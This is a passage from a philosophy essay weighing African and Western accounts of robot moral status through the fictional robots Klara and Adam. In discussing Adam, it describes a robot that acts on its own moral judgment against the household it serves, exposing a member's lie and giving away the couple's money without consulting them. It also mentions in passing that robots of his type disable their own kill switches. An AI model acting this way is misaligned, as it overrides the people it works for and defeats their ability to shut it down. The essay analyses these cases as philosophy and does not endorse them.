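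The 2020 sentence may also be a remark about the order of research, in which debates about rights draw on debates about agency. This reading is plausible because the article mostly classifies fields, though "must" is a strong word for such a remark. Moor goes further than Segun on this point, writing that ethical robots without full agency would not have rights.

The simplest explanation is that Segun changed his mind, or was not thinking of the earlier sentence when he wrote the later paragraph. The 2024 paper does not cite the 2020 article, and no text found so far resolves the conflict.

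## Two fictional robots judged by African and Western accounts

Segun's likely moral patients are machines that do a job, such as robot nannies, and he does not ask whether they are kind or clever. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) ask which of two robots from novels, one loving and the other brilliant, is a person. The robots' histories and characters also make them a good test for other accounts.

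### Klara and Adam

Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a solar-powered "artificial friend" whom a family buys as a companion for Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother has already lost one child and plans for Klara to replace Josie if she dies. Klara comes to think the plan would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her.

Jecker and colleagues apply the same thought to Klara. They work from ubuntu, an African ethic often translated as "humanness", and hold that a being becomes a person by joining a community and relating well to its members. Klara does this, so on their view she is a person with high moral standing. Newer models in the shop are technically better, but the shop's manager could never feel for them as she did for Klara's generation.

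Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, lives with his owner Charlie and Charlie's girlfriend Miranda. Miranda's closest friend killed herself after being raped, and Adam discovers that Miranda lied in court to convict the rapist. He reports the lie, which sends Miranda to prison, and gives away the money he has earned for the couple, who had hoped to buy a home and adopt a small boy. Enraged, Charlie kills Adam with a hammer. Alan Turing, still alive in the novel's alternative 1980s, tells Charlie that Adam was sentient.

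Jecker and colleagues conclude that Adam is not a person in the African sense, because he shows no loyalty or mercy and never becomes part of a human community. They think Kantians would call him a person because he can reason about moral principles, and utilitarians would because he can feel pleasure and pain.

The second of these claims is doubtful. If sentience were enough for personhood, a mouse would be a person, but few utilitarians would grant a mouse more than moral status. Some of the contrast between the African and Western verdicts on Adam therefore comes from using "person" in two senses.

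Jecker and colleagues also write that Adam is "not a mere object". They draw on a view they attribute to the Bulsa, a people of Ghana, that beings in a relationship with humans deserve some respect. People may reprogram or even destroy a dangerous robot, but there is a strong presumption against doing so as brazenly as Charlie does. This position is close to Segun's idea of a moral patient, and it does not depend on Adam's virtue.

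### Who should be saved first?

Suppose someone can save either Klara or Josie, but not both. Jecker and colleagues hold that, other things being equal, both people and robots should save the human. They hold this even for an imagined "Klara-Q+", who relates to Josie better than any human could. But they would save Klara over a human such as Hitler.

They find a similar preference among American soldiers in Iraq, who gave medals and funerals to bomb-disposal robots but still sent the robots into danger to spare human lives. This shows that people can be attached to a machine and still put humans first, but not that they are right to do so.

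Gordon (2022) asked in a commentary, *The African Relational Account of Social Robots*, whether the account was a step back. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei answered in *Two Steps Forward* (2022), quoting three of Gordon's objections.

One concerns intelligence. Jecker and colleagues had written that intelligence matters morally when it serves social life, as Klara's does, but does not make anyone a person. Gordon replies that a machine applies its intelligence to everything it does. Jecker and colleagues agree but don't think this undermines their view, and they seem to be right. A doctor's good memory is useful for many things, but it can still matter morally because it helps her patients.

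Gordon's objection about the meaning of "pro-social" is harder to answer. He thinks that Adam acted well from an impersonal moral standpoint, because lying is wrong, and that an ethic which denies Adam personhood is "deeply wrong". Jecker and colleagues answer that Adam knowingly ruined the family that had taken him in, and gave them no chance to deliberate with him about it. They add that Miranda lied partly to stop a murderer from killing again, but in their own earlier summary Miranda's friend took her own life. This mistake doesn't undermine their complaint that Adam betrayed the family. But a man who reported his sister's perjury without warning her would still have full moral status, even if he were a bad brother.

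Gordon also thinks it arbitrary to prefer Klara only to the very worst human beings. The authors reply that Klara is a person and those who commit genocide are not. In the original paper, however, they said that factors other than moral status decide such cases. The new reason also applies too widely. On Menkiti's view, which they use, personhood comes gradually, so a newborn is not yet a person and Klara would seem to come before the newborn. They could protect the newborn by appealing to what the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls the "tie of birth", which they use elsewhere to explain why people with severe cognitive impairments have the same status as other humans, but then the tie would decide the case instead of personhood.

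A related charge is speciesism, the unjustified favouring of one's own species. Gordon argues that if a human and a robot relate to others equally well, species is the only reason left to save the human. Jecker and colleagues reply that people have morally significant connections to other humans, and that aliens without those connections might reasonably choose differently. This gives humans a reason to save humans, but it doesn't explain why a robot should do the same. In their first paper, Jecker and colleagues had rejected an appeal to special ties within a kind because it would let robots favour one another.

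Gordon is more generous towards Adam than the other side is. In a note, Gordon writes that robots like those in the paper would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future.

### Virtue or the capacity to relate

Other African accounts differ from that of Jecker and colleagues on Adam, partly because they use a different idea of personhood. Wareham distinguishes a minimal account, which sets the threshold for the high moral status that people usually attribute to human beings, from a maximal account, which describes a moral excellence that people may never fully reach. President Kaunda of Zambia reportedly confused guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person". He meant it as high praise, but they thought he was remarking that she was human.

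Wareham knows of nobody who makes excellence a condition of having rights, but Jecker and colleagues write that on many African accounts a human being who fails to achieve personhood lacks full moral status. They disagree about what African philosophers believe, and Adam's case depends on who is right. If virtue is an ideal rather than a requirement for moral status, his treatment of Miranda counts against his character but does not affect his moral status.

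Wareham's own minimal test, taken from Metz, is that a person must be able to be both the subject and the object of communal relationships. Adam would probably pass, because after his death the couple miss him and agree that he cared for them in his own way. Jecker and colleagues say that he lacked the capacity to join a community, but most of their evidence is about how he behaved, and a being can have a capacity that it uses badly.

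To show that an AI could be a subject, Wareham argues that it is worse to deny status to a being that has it than to grant status to one that lacks it. Wareham also cites the philosopher Mark Bedau's point that, to pass for human in conversation, an unthinking device would need to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. On this argument, a machine that consistently seems to care about people is unlikely to be faking. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, because language models hold convincing conversations without storing a reply to every possible remark. The amount of storage Bedau's device would need is therefore little evidence of whether they care.

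Wareham cites a 2004 work by Libin and Libin as evidence that people treat robots as companions, and also points to the sympathy audiences feel for artificial characters in *Chappie*, *Blade Runner* and *Westworld*. The research is the better support, though it predates the machines at issue. These audiences mostly respond to human actors and to scripts that give the characters an inner life. Klara raises the same problem, since readers who love her are responding to Ishiguro's prose.

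Xu also requires an AI to be both subject and object, but holds that moral status comes in degrees and increases with an AI's communal capacities. Xu defends this view by arguing that AI can behave morally and have moral dispositions. Klara would have a high moral status on this account, and Adam a somewhat lower one. A robot nanny that people loved, but that could not identify with anyone or care about them, would have no moral status, although Segun would grant it some.

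Like Jecker and colleagues, Molefe (2019), in *Personhood, Animals And Robots In African Philosophy*, treats personhood as something a being achieves, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that this ethic excludes robots from the moral community for more or less the same reasons that it excludes animals. Presumably neither can set out to develop a good character. If so, the dispute over Klara is about whether her kindness is a virtue or only looks like one, and appealing to African values will not settle it.

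African philosophers also disagree about animals. In *Social Robots as Persons in Community*, Tshivhase (2023) says the Afro-communitarian view of persons has room for animals and the environment, and asks whether it could also include social robots. Segun's inclusion of pets and trees fits better with Tshivhase's starting point than with Molefe's.

### Sentience and personhood in Western accounts

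Much of the current Western debate about AI focuses on sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that advocates and sceptics of moral status for AI mostly share the assumption that it depends on sentience. Among the advocates, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a sceptic, argues that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms, and that people should worry more about machines misleading them.

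If Turing is right about Adam, sentientists must count him as a moral patient, however badly he treats his family. Klara's status is less clear because the novel never establishes whether she feels anything, so Jecker and colleagues leave it open on the utilitarian view. Sebo and Long's principle would still give her some protection if there were a realistic chance that she was conscious.

Not every Western philosopher accepts the focus on sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue that some AI systems may have well-being without consciousness. If they are right, a robot that feels nothing could still meet Metz's condition that an object's life must be able to go well or badly, though it would probably need something like desires. Segun could then accept the condition without requiring consciousness.

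Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that personhood matters more than sentience. They note that almost everyone agrees pigs are sentient, but that this does little to help pigs. They take their account of personhood from the American philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good for oneself.

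Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. A sense of justice, for instance, involves a desire to act justly. On some theories, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at it, which a machine without feelings could not do. On others, it means being disposed to bring the thing about, which such a machine might manage. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens with different philosophies could all accept, so it cannot depend on the first kind of theory. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this argument is not enough by itself, since Rawls may simply have assumed that persons are sentient, so they also examine each power separately. Judging whether a policy violates someone's basic liberties, for example, is a cognitive task, and Rawls does not require any particular experience to accompany it.

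They do not think any current AI system has the two powers, or that the powers will emerge without deliberate design. A person must also persist, so they doubt that a copy of a language model that ran for a few minutes could be a person, though it might be sentient.

Klara and Adam both persist over time, but Adam looks more like a Rawlsian person. He acts on a sense of justice when he reports Miranda, and robots of his type form their own aims, including disabling their kill switches. Klara's aims centre on what is best for Josie. Her devotion makes her a person for Jecker and colleagues, but it could count against her on Rawls's account, because he thought that agents with no ends of their own would have nothing to advance by cooperating.

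This account is still partly relational. The two powers enable a being to cooperate on fair terms and justify its conduct to others, and a Rawlsian could share the complaint that Adam gave his family no chance to deliberate. A being can matter without being conscious on this account, as it can on Segun's. But this account treats rationality as relevant, which Segun thinks it is not, and a simple robot nanny would not qualify.

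Pasandi and Pasandi use the same two novels to support a relational account that draws more on feminist and posthumanist theory than on African ethics. They treat Klara as a case of moral consideration without proof of an inner life, and Adam as a case in which moral agency leads to a claim to be a moral patient.

### Relational premises against robot rights

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) show that relational premises can also lead to a different conclusion from Segun's. They hold that human life is embodied and social from the start, and cite Birhane's earlier essay on the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In their view, technology is part of that life, as a cane extends a blind person's reach. A robot is therefore something people use to relate to the world and to one another, not the kind of being that can be granted or denied rights.

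They accept that people can love machines, such as cars and espresso makers. Looking after a thing can also honour the person who made it or gave it. On this view, Josie's family would have reason to treat Klara well, but that reason would come from the people around her.

Birhane and van Dijk's most useful comparison is with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger. The stranger was an actor and felt no pain, though some participants were traumatised by what they thought they had done. Birhane and van Dijk compare the robot to the actor and argue that cruelty to it may damage the person who is cruel, or society, but does the robot no injustice.

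The comparison with Milgram's experiment seriously challenges Segun's argument about robot nannies, because he asks only how people respond to the robot, and Milgram's participants responded to pain that did not exist. The comparison works only if the robot feels nothing, so it is a weaker objection in the case of Adam, who is sentient if Turing is right. Birhane and van Dijk would answer that no robot comes close to being like Adam, and that they doubt one ever will.

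They also argue that debates about robot rights distract from harm to people. In 2019 a delivery robot blocked a kerb ramp and left Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, stuck in the road. They write that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is like protecting the gun instead of the victim. Segun shares much of this concern, and in the 2024 paper he cites Birhane on "algorithmic colonization". But one can put human welfare first and still allow that robots could matter morally. Jecker and colleagues try to do this, and they blame the harm on companies that design robots for profit.

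Wright (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, summarises another argument on the human side, in which Cindy Friedman uses ubuntu to oppose replacing human connections with connections to humanoid robots. Jecker and colleagues draw on the same ethic to welcome a robot like Klara as a person.

### Segun's test applied to Klara and Adam

Segun does not discuss either novel, so the verdicts attributed to him here are inferences. The table compares them with the verdicts for the other accounts, and marks a verdict as inferred if the account's defenders do not give it.

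| Account | What it requires that Segun does not | Klara | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jecker and colleagues | Pro-social virtues, for personhood | Person | Not a person, but not a mere object |
| Wareham | Capacity to be a subject as well as an object | Person (inferred) | Probably a person (inferred) |
| Xu | Capacity to be both, which comes in degrees | High status (inferred) | Some status (inferred) |
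| Molefe | Personhood as a moral achievement | Excluded (inferred) | Excluded (inferred) |
| Sentientism | Felt experience | Uncertain (inferred) | Moral patient (inferred) |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | A sense of justice and a conception of the good | Doubtful (inferred) | Probably a person (inferred) |
| Birhane and van Dijk | Lived, embodied experience | No rights (inferred) | No rights (inferred) |
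| Segun | Nothing further | Moral patient (inferred) | Probably a moral patient (inferred) |

The verdicts do not divide along African and Western lines. Wareham's African account probably gives the same verdict on Adam as Rawls's, and Molefe, like Birhane and van Dijk, excludes both robots. Both traditions also include accounts that do not require sentience.

Segun would readily count Klara as a moral patient because Josie's family take her into their home and care about her. She would still be one if she felt nothing in return and her kindness were only programmed.

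Adam is a harder case. Before Adam is set up, Charlie imagines that he will be like a child to the couple and that the three of them will be a family, which is very close to what Metz means by identity. Adam's failings as a son would not count against him, because Segun does not require the object of a relationship to be loyal or merciful. If the capacity to be the object of such a relationship is enough, Adam is a moral patient throughout the novel.

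If Segun requires an actual relationship, Adam's moral status depends on how the couple feel about him. He has it while they think of him as family, and perhaps again when they miss him. He is least likely to have it when Charlie picks up the hammer, because the couple hate him then.
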